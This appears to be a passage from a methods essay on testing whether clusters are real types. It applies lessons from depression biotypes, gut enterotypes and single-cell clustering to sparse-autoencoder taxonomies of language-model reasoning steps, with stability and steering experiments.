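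Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression*, repeated the procedure on 187 Dutch patients with depression, anxiety or both. The variance ratio peaked at 109 with three clusters, where the silhouette was 0.34. They then ran the same clustering on surrogate data from a single two-dimensional normal distribution with the same covariance. The real data did not score significantly higher than the surrogate data on either measure (p = 0.45 for the variance ratio and 0.19 for the silhouette).

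We can check this roughly by hand. CCA scores are uncorrelated, and standard software gives them equal spread, so a matching normal cloud is round. Cutting a round normal cloud of 187 points into three equal wedges gives a variance ratio of about 107, close to the 109 in the real data, and four wedges also give about 107. If the patients form one cloud, chance could easily produce three clusters in one sample and four in another.

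The retest is weaker evidence about depression itself. On the patients used to fit it, CCA found correlations of 0.99 and 0.97 between brain and symptoms, but it found correlations just as high when the symptoms were shuffled among patients. On held-out patients, the correlations fell to 0.07 and −0.07. The two axes in the Dutch data may therefore be mostly noise, in which case they would not reveal real subtypes. The original patients were all in a depressive episode that had resisted treatment, whereas about 30% of the Dutch patients were not depressed when scanned. Dinga and colleagues accept that their study is not a direct replication. Their firmest conclusion is that the method can produce near-perfect correlations and an "optimal" number of clusters even when the data contain no real correlations or clusters.

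The best evidence for the biotypes comes from treatment. Drysdale and colleagues followed 124 patients who received magnetic stimulation of the brain. Symptoms fell by more than a quarter in 33 of the 40 patients in biotype 1, compared with 25 of 41 in biotype 3, 8 of 27 in biotype 4 and 4 of 16 in biotype 2. But these differences could arise without separate groups if the chance of a response varies smoothly along the two axes. In that case, as Dinga and colleagues point out, a small move across a boundary would change a patient's predicted chance of improvement from 80% to 20%, and doctors would do better to use the scores directly. Adding the biotype to a set of brain measurements raised the accuracy of predictions from 78% to 90%. The two continuous scores might have helped as much, which would be worth testing.

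Drysdale and colleagues called their four biotypes "just one, initial solution", noted signs of further subtypes nested inside them, and asked for replication in independent data, including an equally large sample from a single site. Later research has tried other ways to define biotypes. *Personalized brain circuit scores identify clinically distinct biotypes in depression and anxiety* starts from a small set of brain measurements chosen on theoretical grounds, rather than searching tens of thousands of measurements for correlations with symptoms.

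### Three types of gut

Arumugam, Raes and colleagues (2011), in *Enterotypes of the human gut microbiome*, measured the bacteria in 33 stool samples from Europe, Japan and the United States. They reported three "enterotypes", marked by high levels of *Bacteroides*, *Prevotella* or *Ruminococcus*, and concluded that the variation in gut bacteria between people is "generally stratified, not continuous". Data from 154 Americans and 85 Danes also gave three clusters, though the third had different characteristic bacteria.

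EMBL's *Enterotyping*, a tutorial by the original team, explains how they chose the number of clusters. They measured the distance between samples with the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the shares of each kind of bacteria. They then ran a method related to k-means with a range of cluster numbers and kept the number with the highest variance ratio.

Unlike Drysdale and colleagues, Arumugam and colleagues tested for clusters in their original paper. The real clusters had a higher silhouette than clusters in randomised data. They thought the difference might reflect relationships between bacteria that occur together, which suggests that the randomisation broke those relationships. If so, a smooth gradient could pass the test too, because the abundances of two kinds of bacteria that gradually replace each other are also related. The tutorial describes a comparison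 with samples simulated from a continuum, and says that a significant result could "arise from a poor choice of model".

The plots probably made the three enterotypes look more distinct than they were. The team used between-class analysis, which takes the cluster labels as given and finds the axes that best separate them. The tutorial now recommends a plot based only on the distances between samples.

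In *A Guide to Enterotypes across the Human Body*, Koren, Knights and colleagues (2013) pooled data from a large American project with 16 other studies and tried five distance measures. They scored the clusters by variance ratio, silhouette and prediction strength. Prediction strength measures how well clusters found in one part of the data predict which samples belong together in another part.

Most of the gut data gave at best moderate support for two clusters, and only with one of the five distance measures. *Bacteroides* levels varied smoothly, with most people between the high and low extremes. *Prevotella* came closer to defining a type because it was abundant in a few people and rare or absent in most. In one set of 124 European samples, this pattern produced strong support for two clusters.

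Koren and colleagues also checked whether the scores could detect real clusters. They created 100 artificial communities, each with 90% of its bacteria drawn from a shared distribution and 10% from one of four others, so the correct number of clusters was four.

| Distance measure | Prediction strength | Silhouette | Variance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bray–Curtis | Four | No support | Not four |
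| Jensen–Shannon divergence | Four | Weak support for three to five | Four |
| Its square root | Four | No support | Not four |

The silhouette score mostly missed these clusters, presumably because the shared 90% kept all the communities close together. Language-model activations may also share a large common part, so real but subtle groups in them could still have a low silhouette score.

Vaginal bacteria gave a much clearer result. Using prediction strength, Koren and colleagues found strong support for two clusters in two separate data sets, with most of the distance measures. In a smaller set of samples, the split between communities dominated by *Lactobacillus* and communities without it had a silhouette of 0.89, far above the 0.63 for an evenly filled line cut in half. The number of clusters still depended on the level of detail. When the team counted species instead of broader groups,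 five clusters scored 0.79, one for each of four *Lactobacillus* species and one for communities with none, and eight clusters scored the same. Koren and colleagues judged these results against fixed thresholds and did not simulate data without clusters, so the results have no error rate. But the agreement across data sets and distance measures makes it unlikely that one method produced the clusters by accident.

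The original team's position has changed less than the criticism might suggest. In 2011, Arumugam and colleagues already described enterotypes as less sharply divided than blood groups and as densely populated areas in a space of possible communities. EMBL's enterotype website repeats this description and adds the hypothesis that sparser regions lie between these areas. Some later papers go further towards a continuum. For example, *Microbiota-Mediated Bile Acid Metabolism as a Mechanistic Framework for Precision Nutrition* describes enterotypes as stable states within a continuous landscape.

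The original count of three types has held up less well. According to *Interpreting Prevotella and Bacteroides as biomarkers of diet and lifestyle*, only one of the three original data sets clearly separated the *Bacteroides* group from the third group. A recent review, *The selection of matching donors for patients in fecal microbiota transplantation*, finds reproducible characteristics only for the *Bacteroides* and *Prevotella* types. *Taxonomic diversity of fecal microbiota associated with different metabolic phenotypes* reports four types among residents of Arkhangelsk, Russia, a number chosen because it had one of the best scores for model fit.

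### Cell types that passed a test

Single-cell RNA sequencing measures which genes are active in individual cells. Biologists cluster the cells and often treat each cluster as a cell type, so dividing the data too finely, known as over-clustering, can appear to reveal new types. *A knockoff calibration method to avoid over-clustering in single-cell RNA-sequencing* (DenAdel, Ramseier and colleagues, 2024) explains that testing afterwards for genes that differ between the clusters gives p-values that are too small, the problem that selective inference addresses.

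*Significance analysis for clustering with single-cell RNA-sequencing data* (2023) presents a clustering method that arranges cells in a tree and tests whether each split is clearer than a statistical model of a single population would produce. The method can also test clusters from any other algorithm. It identified several cases of over-clustering in atlases of human lung cells and the mouse cerebellum, and recovered cell types that biologists had already validated by experiment.

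Those validated types are the most convincing success here because the splits were clearer than a single-population model could explain, and experiments supported the same distinctions. The test alone would be less convincing, because cells that mature gradually could pass it without forming separate types. The over-clustered groups also show that a retest can support some categories in a taxonomy and show that others are too fine.

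*CHOIR improves significance-based detection of cell types and states from single-cell data* (2025) says that most popular clustering tools don't test their results for significance.

### When the silhouette compares different maps

Biologists also use the silhouette to compare ways of combining data from several laboratories. Cells of the same type can look different because of equipment or procedures, and integration methods are designed to remove those differences while keeping the biological ones. Each method produces an embedding, a map in which similar cells should lie close together. To judge the map, researchers often compute two silhouette scores. They want a high score when they group cells by type and a score near zero when they group them by sample, which should mean that the samples are well mixed.

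Rautenstrauch and Ohler (2025), in *Shortcomings of silhouette in single-cell integration benchmarking*, show that both uses can mislead. The second can mislead because b counts only the nearest other cluster. Suppose four samples form two pairs. The samples in each pair overlap completely, with an average distance of 1 between cells, but the pairs are 100 apart. For a typical cell, a = 1 and b = 1, so the silhouette is 0 and the samples seem perfectly mixed. If b were the average distance to all three other samples, it would be 67, and the silhouette would be 0.99.

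This also happened in real data. For 24,704 bone marrow cells from four donors at two sites, maps in which the sites remained further apart scored better. On an atlas of human breast cells, the score ranked the methods in reverse order. Rautenstrauch and Ohler found the mixing score in 66 publications in Nature Portfolio journals alone. They proposed a corrected version that averages over all the other samples. It became the default in scib-metrics, a software package for these comparisons, in July 2025.

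When researchers group cells by type, the silhouette score is higher for compact, round groups, but a real cell type can form a long or curved one. Two maps can therefore represent the biology equally well and still get different scores.

Rautenstrauch and Ohler don't object to using the silhouette to compare values of k on one map, which was its original purpose. Their criticism applies to comparing scores between layers or models, since each has its own map. It also applies to the experiment in which Cho and colleagues clustered answers by meaning and then scored the same clusters by attribution. A low score there might mean the groups overlapped in the attribution space, or only that their shapes didn't suit the silhouette.

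### What carries over to activations

Brain scans, gut samples and gene measurements, like activations, have many variables that rise and fall together. But activation studies usually have far more data points. Venhoff and colleagues had 430,122 sentences, while Dinga and colleagues had 187 patients and 37,675 measurements for each, which made it easy to find strong correlations by chance.

Researchers can also sample a model again whenever they like. Koren and colleagues expect apparent boundaries between gut types in small groups of people to blur as more people with intermediate levels of *Bacteroides* are added to the data. Researchers could look for the same blurring in a model by writing prompts designed to produce behaviour between two categories. Collecting more answers to the same prompts might not be enough, because the choice of prompts can create a gap or hide one. Similarly,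 the size of the *Prevotella*-rich group in the gut data depends heavily on who takes part, since seven of the 13 samples richest in *Prevotella* came from people in non-Western populations.

The other advantage is that researchers can shift a model's activation in small steps from one cluster's centre to the next and record whether the behaviour changes gradually or abruptly. Magnetic stimulation changes a patient's brain, but no doctor can move a patient from one biotype to another while keeping everything else the same.

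## Repeated runs and causal tests of a reasoning taxonomy

Venhoff and colleagues tested their taxonomy of reasoning steps more thoroughly than most teams do. In the ICML 2026 version of their paper, they retrained an SAE from new random starting points to see whether the same categories came back. They also used the categories to steer other models. The curve they used to choose a dictionary size before these tests is weaker evidence than the tests themselves.

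### A rising score and its elbow

The average of the team's three grades rose with dictionary size and seemed to level off at 10 to 20 categories. A continuum could produce much the same curve. Suppose that sentences lie evenly along a line, that the categories are k equal slices of it, and that the grader considers two slices similar only if they are neighbours. Of the k(k − 1)/2 pairs of slices, k − 1 are neighbours. The share of distinct pairs, which is how the team measured independence, is therefore

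1 − 2/k

This is 0.60 for 5 slices, 0.80 for 10, 0.87 for 15, 0.90 for 20 and 0.96 for 50. The curve is an upside-down 1/k curve, so Kneedle would again put the elbow at about 16 on the team's grid and at a different value on another grid.

The result depends on how the grader judges similarity. If it rated two slices as similar whenever the distance between them was within a fifth of the line's length, the score would be near 0.6 at every size. But thinner slices also contain sentences that are more alike, which should raise the other two grades.

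Rescaling can also create an elbow. Stretching one combined score to run from 0 to 1 only changes the labels on the axis, but the appendix describes rescaling "each metric". If the team rescaled the three grades separately and then averaged them, the rescaling also changed how much each grade counts, and could have changed which configuration scored best.

| Categories | Grade A | Grade B | Plain average | Average after rescaling each grade |
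|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 15 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 1 |

The plain average rises almost in a straight line. After rescaling, it bends sharply at 10, because grade A, which hardly varies, now counts as much as grade B. The team also rescaled over all six layers of a model at once, so one layer with very poor scores would compress the curves for the other five into a narrow band near the top, where they would look flat.

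The grades are also noisy. When people regraded a sample, agreement was between 0.45 and 0.52 on scales where 1 is perfect, although it was much higher for clearly defined categories.

The team chose 15 categories for four of the nine models, 10 for another four, and 5, the smallest size on the grid, for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. A curve can't have an elbow at its first point, because an elbow needs a steeper stretch before it.

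Some categories look like products of the data or the wording. The list for QwQ-32B includes "Speculating answer choices", for sentences in which the model guesses at the options of a multiple-choice question because it can't see them. This category probably exists because of how the team presented the prompts. The ten categories for Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B (ORZ-7B) include both "Performing Calculation Steps" and "Calculation Steps". Judging by the examples, sentences in the first mostly announce a calculation, while those in the second carry it out. This is a real difference, but it may not be one between two mechanisms of reasoning.

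### Retraining with new seeds

An SAE's starting weights are random, so training with a different seed can produce different units. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how often this happens. They trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They then used an algorithm to pair each unit in one SAE with a unit in the other so that the average similarity was as high as possible.

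Each unit has an encoder vector that determines when it activates and a decoder vector that it adds to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose counted a unit as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched those of the same unit in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this definition, two SAEs with 131,000 units each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their units, while SAEs with about 33,000 units trained on the much smaller Pythia-160M shared 42%. Even with nine seeds, about 35% of the units in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

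Many of the unshared units were still easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for accuracy. The closest available partner in the other run responded to fragments of longer words. So a category can have a clear, accurate name and still fail to reappear when someone retrains the SAE. Paulo and Belrose conclude that people should treat SAE units as a useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

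Venhoff and colleagues ran a version of this test on ORZ-7B, with a dictionary size of 15 and five seeds. On average across the ten pairs of runs, 93.3% of categories had a match with a similarity above 0.7, and the average similarity was 0.886. In the worst pair, 12 of the 15 categories matched. Three of the runs matched one another completely. They conclude that the taxonomy mainly reflects the geometry of the activations rather than the seed.

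That is good evidence that the 15 categories were not an accident of a single run, but several things limit what else it can support.

The comparison with 30% is uneven because the dictionaries differ greatly in size. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as dictionaries grow, which Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge. A dictionary of 15 could be more stable than one of 131,000 simply because there are fewer ways to divide the data into 15 broad parts.

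The threshold of 0.7 may also be too easy to pass here. It made sense for the large SAEs because it separated a group of high similarities from a group of low ones. Two random directions in Pythia-160M would have a similarity of around 0.04, but the decoder vectors within each of Venhoff and colleagues' own SAEs were almost parallel. Suppose two categories in one run have a similarity of 0.98, or an angle of about 11 degrees. A category in another run with a similarity of 0.9 to the first is about 26 degrees from it, and so at most 38 degrees from the second. Its similarity to the second is then at least 0.79, so it would count as a match for either.

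The average of 0.886 suggests that the vectors in this test were not all nearly parallel, but the paper doesn't specify whether the team compared encoder or decoder vectors. Readers would need the similarity between categories that the algorithm did not pair to tell whether the paired ones are unusually similar. If unpaired categories also scored above 0.7, the 93.3% would be very weak evidence that the paired categories match.

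The five runs also used a different SAE from the one in the published taxonomy. They were at layer 16 with 15 categories, while the team's chosen taxonomy for ORZ-7B has 10 categories and comes from layer 20. The 15 categories that a human annotator labelled for this model can't be those 10 either. The team retrained only with 15 categories, so the result can't show whether 15 is better than 10 or 20.

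Runs with different seeds can also produce different categories while recovering the same broader structure. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each SAE unit was to reappear in a new run. The stable units carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the next token. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. But groups of unstable units often spanned the same few dimensions in every run, and only the directions within those dimensions changed. A low match rate between runs therefore doesn't show that the activations lack structure.

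### Stability at the wrong k

Researchers often use stability to choose k. *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál, 2006) showed that the usual argument for doing so fails for an idealised k-means that always finds the lowest possible inertia. The argument is that too many centres force an algorithm to split a real group at random and too few force it to merge groups at random, so only the right k should give the same result every time.

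They defined stability by drawing two large samples from the same source, clustering each, and measuring how often the two results disagree about whether a pair of points belongs together. They proved that, whether or not k is correct, this disagreement shrinks to zero as the samples grow if there is a single best solution for that k, and persists if a symmetry in the data makes two or more solutions equally good.

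One of their examples has points spread evenly over two intervals, from 0 to 4 and from 12 to 16, which form two obvious groups. With k = 3, k-means has to split one of them. Since each holds half the points, splitting either works equally well, and small random differences between samples decide which one is split. When two samples lead to different choices, the results disagree on a quarter of all pairs of points. But if one interval holds slightly more points than the other, splitting the fuller one is always better, so k = 3 becomes perfectly stable in large samples even though it is still the wrong number of clusters.

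The opposite failure occurs if the example is extended so that each interval holds 45% of the points and the remaining 10% form two tight groups of equal size at 7.5 and 8.5. There are now four separated groups. With k = 4, the correct partition has an average squared distance of 1.20. K-means can reduce this to 0.78 by merging the two small groups and splitting one of the intervals. Splitting either interval gives the same average, so the result is unstable even though k is right.

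| Data | Groups | k | Result in large samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal intervals | 2 | 3 | Unstable |
| Two slightly unequal intervals | 2 | 3 | Stable |
| Two equal intervals and two small groups | 4 | 4 | Unstable |
| One even line | 1 | Any | Stable |

The even line is the most worrying case for a taxonomy. Ben-David and colleagues point out that it has one best solution for every k, which is to cut it into equal slices. A stretched cloud with a single peak behaves similarly for k = 2, because the best cut is always across the longest axis. Real data are rarely symmetric, so we should expect stability at almost any k in large samples.

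von Luxburg (2010), in *Clustering stability*, defends the method to some extent. Real k-means starts from random centres and can get stuck in a solution that is only locally good. If the data form two well-separated normal groups and k = 3, the algorithm tends to keep whichever centres it started with in each group. With a suitable way of choosing the starting centres, about half of the runs split the first group and half split the second. With k = 2, nearly every run finds the two groups. So where separated groups exist, instability is a useful warning that k is too large. When k is too small, the result can be stable or unstable, depending on details of the data.

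On this argument, the 93.3% for ORZ-7B is some evidence that the number of real groups is not far below 15. However, von Luxburg assumes that compact, well-separated groups exist, proves the result only in a simple one-dimensional setting, and expects it to hold for roughly ten groups but not for a hundred. The argument also concerns k-means rather than SAEs.

On the even line, random starts don't help to expose a wrong k. K-means stops only when every centre is in the middle of its slice and every boundary is midway between two centres. This requires neighbouring slices to have equal lengths, so for any given k the algorithm can stop at only one set of slices, wherever it starts.

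Small shifts in a boundary are more informative than the overall match. When a boundary runs through a dense region, each new sample moves it slightly and some points change sides, whereas hardly any do if it lies in a gap. Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) proved that a clustering must be stable if few points lie near its boundaries. They also found exceptions to the converse, stable clusterings whose boundaries cross dense regions, but von Luxburg considers these artificial.

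In practice the shifts can be tiny. The reasoning data has 430,122 sentences. If we draw two samples of that many points uniformly from a line and cut each sample in two with k-means, the cuts typically differ by about 0.05% of the line's length, so about one point in 2,000 changes sides. A test that counts matched categories can't distinguish a cut that moves this little from a cut at a real gap. Venhoff and colleagues also kept the sentences fixed and changed only the seed, so their test wouldn't detect these shifts.

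von Luxburg also shows that instability tends to grow with k even when the points are spread evenly over a square. Anyone who simply picks the most stable k will therefore lean towards small numbers. The remedy is to run the same stability test on data without clusters and compare, which is the same advice as for the silhouette.

Chetlapalli, Liao and colleagues (2026) rely on stability in this way in *Diverse by Reasoning*. They wanted to pick a few language models whose combined forecasts would be as good as those of a large crowd. They collected reasoning traces from 25 models on 350 questions, averaged the embeddings for each model, and clustered the 25 averages. The silhouette score was highest at K = 2 (0.334), but they chose K = 3 (0.237). With one representative from each of two clusters, votes would often tie, and on one benchmark a tie-break would have settled 72 of the 100 questions.

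To check the three clusters, they resampled the 350 questions 500 times, with repeats allowed, and reclustered the models each time. They scored each original cluster by its overlap with the most similar new one, which is the number of models in both divided by the number in either. The average score was 0.767. By comparison, a cluster of eight models with one member replaced would score 7/9, or about 0.78.

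This suggests that the groups don't depend heavily on which questions the team asked. But every repeat includes the same 25 models, so the test doesn't show that a different 25 would form three groups. To interpret 0.767, we would need to know what 25 models without any groups would score. A different clustering algorithm, also set to three clusters, put Grok 4.3 in a cluster of its own. Chetlapalli and colleagues say they don't regard the clusters as intrinsic types of language model.

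Their forecasting results don't settle the question either. Three models, each the most central in its cluster, got 81 of 100 yes-or-no forecasts right, compared with 80 for all 25 models voting together. But about 17% of 1,000 random crowds, also made up of one model from each cluster, did at least as well. Since both the central models and the random crowds were drawn from the same clusters, this comparison tests the choice of representatives and not the clusters.

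### Steering base models with the categories

Venhoff and colleagues used a causal test to find out whether training a base model to become a thinking model teaches it new reasoning steps, or only when to use steps it can already carry out. A base model has only learned to predict text. Some thinking models are then trained by reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards correct answers to problems, and others by distillation, in which they learn to copy the written reasoning of a stronger model.

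They tested this by building a hybrid of the two models:

1. The thinking model writes solutions to practice problems. The base model reads them and predicts each next token.
2. Wherever the base model's prediction differs from the thinking model's token, the SAE assigns that position to the category whose unit is most active.
3. Training finds one vector per category that makes the thinking model's token more likely when the team adds it to the base model's activations. A small extra network learns how strongly to apply the vector at each position.
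4. On new problems, both models predict each token. When they agree, the hybrid writes that token. When they disagree, the SAE picks a category, and the base model writes the token with that category's vector added.

The result is the share of the accuracy gap that the hybrid closes:

gap recovered = (hybrid − base) / (thinking − base)

For example, on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, the base model Qwen2.5-32B got 69.5% right and the thinking model ORZ-32B got 97.2%. The hybrid got 95.5%, recovering about 94% of the gap between the two. The table averages each pair's results over three sets of mathematics problems.

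| Thinking model | Training | Categories | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-0.5B | RL | 10 | 95% |
| ORZ-1.5B | RL | 10 | 81% |
| ORZ-7B | RL | 10 | 62% |
| ORZ-32B | RL | 15 | 68% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Distillation | 15 | −2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Distillation | 15 | −3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Distillation | 5 | 19% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distillation | 15 | 20% |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 10 | 20% |

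The RL-trained models average about 76%. The paper gives 11% for distillation, which matches the average only if we include QwQ-32B; the four purely distilled models average about 8%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use steps it already has, while distillation installs new ones, but they concede that their vectors may simply have been harder to train for the distilled models.

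The graders rated the taxonomies about equally good for both kinds of model, but steering worked well for one kind and poorly for the other. So the score that guided the choice of dictionary size doesn't predict how well the categories work for steering.

The table can't show whether the number of categories matters, because models with different numbers of categories also differ in size and training. The result for the R1-Distill-Qwen-14B hybrid suggests that it may not matter much. On the MATH500 competition problems, this hybrid used "Problem Restatement" for 82% of its steering and "Metacognitive Markers" for 17%, yet it recovered about as much as the distilled 32-billion-parameter model did with 15 categories.

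### What the controls rule out

The hybrid gets a lot of help from the thinking model, which runs alongside it and flags every token where the two disagree, and from the extra network, which adjusts the strength of each push. To see which parts mattered, the team repeated the test on ORZ-1.5B and ORZ-32B, using GSM8K and MATH500, with one or more parts randomised.

| What the team randomised | Gap recovered by the two hybrids |
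|---|---|
| Nothing | About 77% for both |
| The category at each position | 20% to 28% |
| The vectors' directions | −28% and −13% |
| Directions and categories | −8% and −1% |
| The positions to steer | −8% and 28% |

These are strong controls. Steering in random directions made the base model worse, so the direction has to be a learned one. Applying the wrong learned vectors still lowered performance by about 50 percentage points. The category that the SAE picks therefore carries information about which vector will help the base model at that moment, and using this information affects whether the model solves the problem. A taxonomy that was only a set of plausible names would not have this effect. The evidence is also stronger than the steering results in *AlgoTrace*, where some vectors worked only at carefully chosen settings.

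The team measured whether answers were correct, but not whether a vector called "Problem Decomposition" made the model break problems down. In the paper's worked example, the ORZ-32B hybrid flags its first answer as seeming too low, checks it and reaches the right one, although the taxonomy for that model has no category for checking. Training fitted each vector to the tokens the thinking model wrote at those positions, so a vector can help for reasons its category's name doesn't describe.

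### Whether arbitrary slices would do as well

A continuum could pass the random-category control too. Suppose the ideal push at each position is a number, spread evenly between 0 and 1 with no groups, and we measure failure by the squared difference between the ideal push and the one we apply. With no push, the average error is 1/3. We then cut the range into ten slices and apply the average push for each slice.

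| Push applied | Share of the error removed |
|---|---|
| Average push for the correct one of ten slices | 99.8% |
| Average push for the correct one of five slices | 99% |
| Average push for the correct one of two slices | 94% |
| The same average push everywhere | 75% |
| Average push for a random one of ten slices | 50% |

Choosing the correct slice does far better than choosing one at random, even though the boundaries are arbitrary. The percentages don't apply to the real models, but the order should be similar whenever nearby positions need similar pushes. The control shows that positions in different categories need different help, but not that there are gaps between the categories or that there are 10 or 15 of them.

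The example also points to a missing control, which is to use a single vector at every position, the steering equivalent of k = 1. In the example, this does better than a random slice. Random categories still recovered 20% to 28% of the real gap, which suggests that the vectors share a useful component, and one shared vector might recover much more. Until someone tests this, we can't tell how much of the 77% comes from having categories at all.

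Steering can also work when categories clearly overlap. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, trained an SAE with 2,048 units on a small thinking model. GPT-5 labelled reasoning steps as reflection (re-examining earlier work), backtracking (switching to a new approach) or other. Silhouette scores for the units most active for each label showed only modest separation between reflection and backtracking, though both were distinct from other. The team could still control both behaviours. Removing the reflection direction from the activations reduced self-checking, and strengthening it had the opposite effect, across several tasks and two models. The team had first discarded units that were active for both behaviours, which helped make the steering vectors specific.

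Venhoff and colleagues report no steering results at other dictionary sizes or for arbitrary partitions in their paper's main text or appendices. Both comparisons would be fairly easy to run with the existing pipeline.

The team could compare sizes by training vectors for 1, 2, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 50 categories on the same model and layer. Recovery that kept rising well past 15 would be evidence against 15 as the number of mechanisms. If two categories did as well as 15, most of the taxonomy's distinctions would be unnecessary for this purpose. A plateau at 10 or 15 would better support the taxonomy, though a continuum also gives diminishing returns, as the example shows.

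Arbitrary partitions could be made by picking 15 sentences at random and assigning every position to the nearest one. This keeps similar positions together but makes the boundaries arbitrary. The team trained three sets of vectors for each model and kept the one that did best on a separate set of problems, so each random partition should also get three attempts. If these partitions also recovered about 77% of the gap, the SAE's boundaries would be no better than random ones for this purpose.

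The outcome isn't obvious in advance. Nearby activations probably need similar pushes, which favours the random partitions, but the steering results from Cho and colleagues suggest that where the boundaries are placed can matter a lot.

Even a clear win for the SAE's categories would not show that they are separate. Shifting activations step by step between two categories' centres could test whether they are. A single abrupt change in behaviour would be evidence of separation only if the same step-by-step shift within one category produced a more gradual change, because networks can respond sharply to smooth changes in their inputs.
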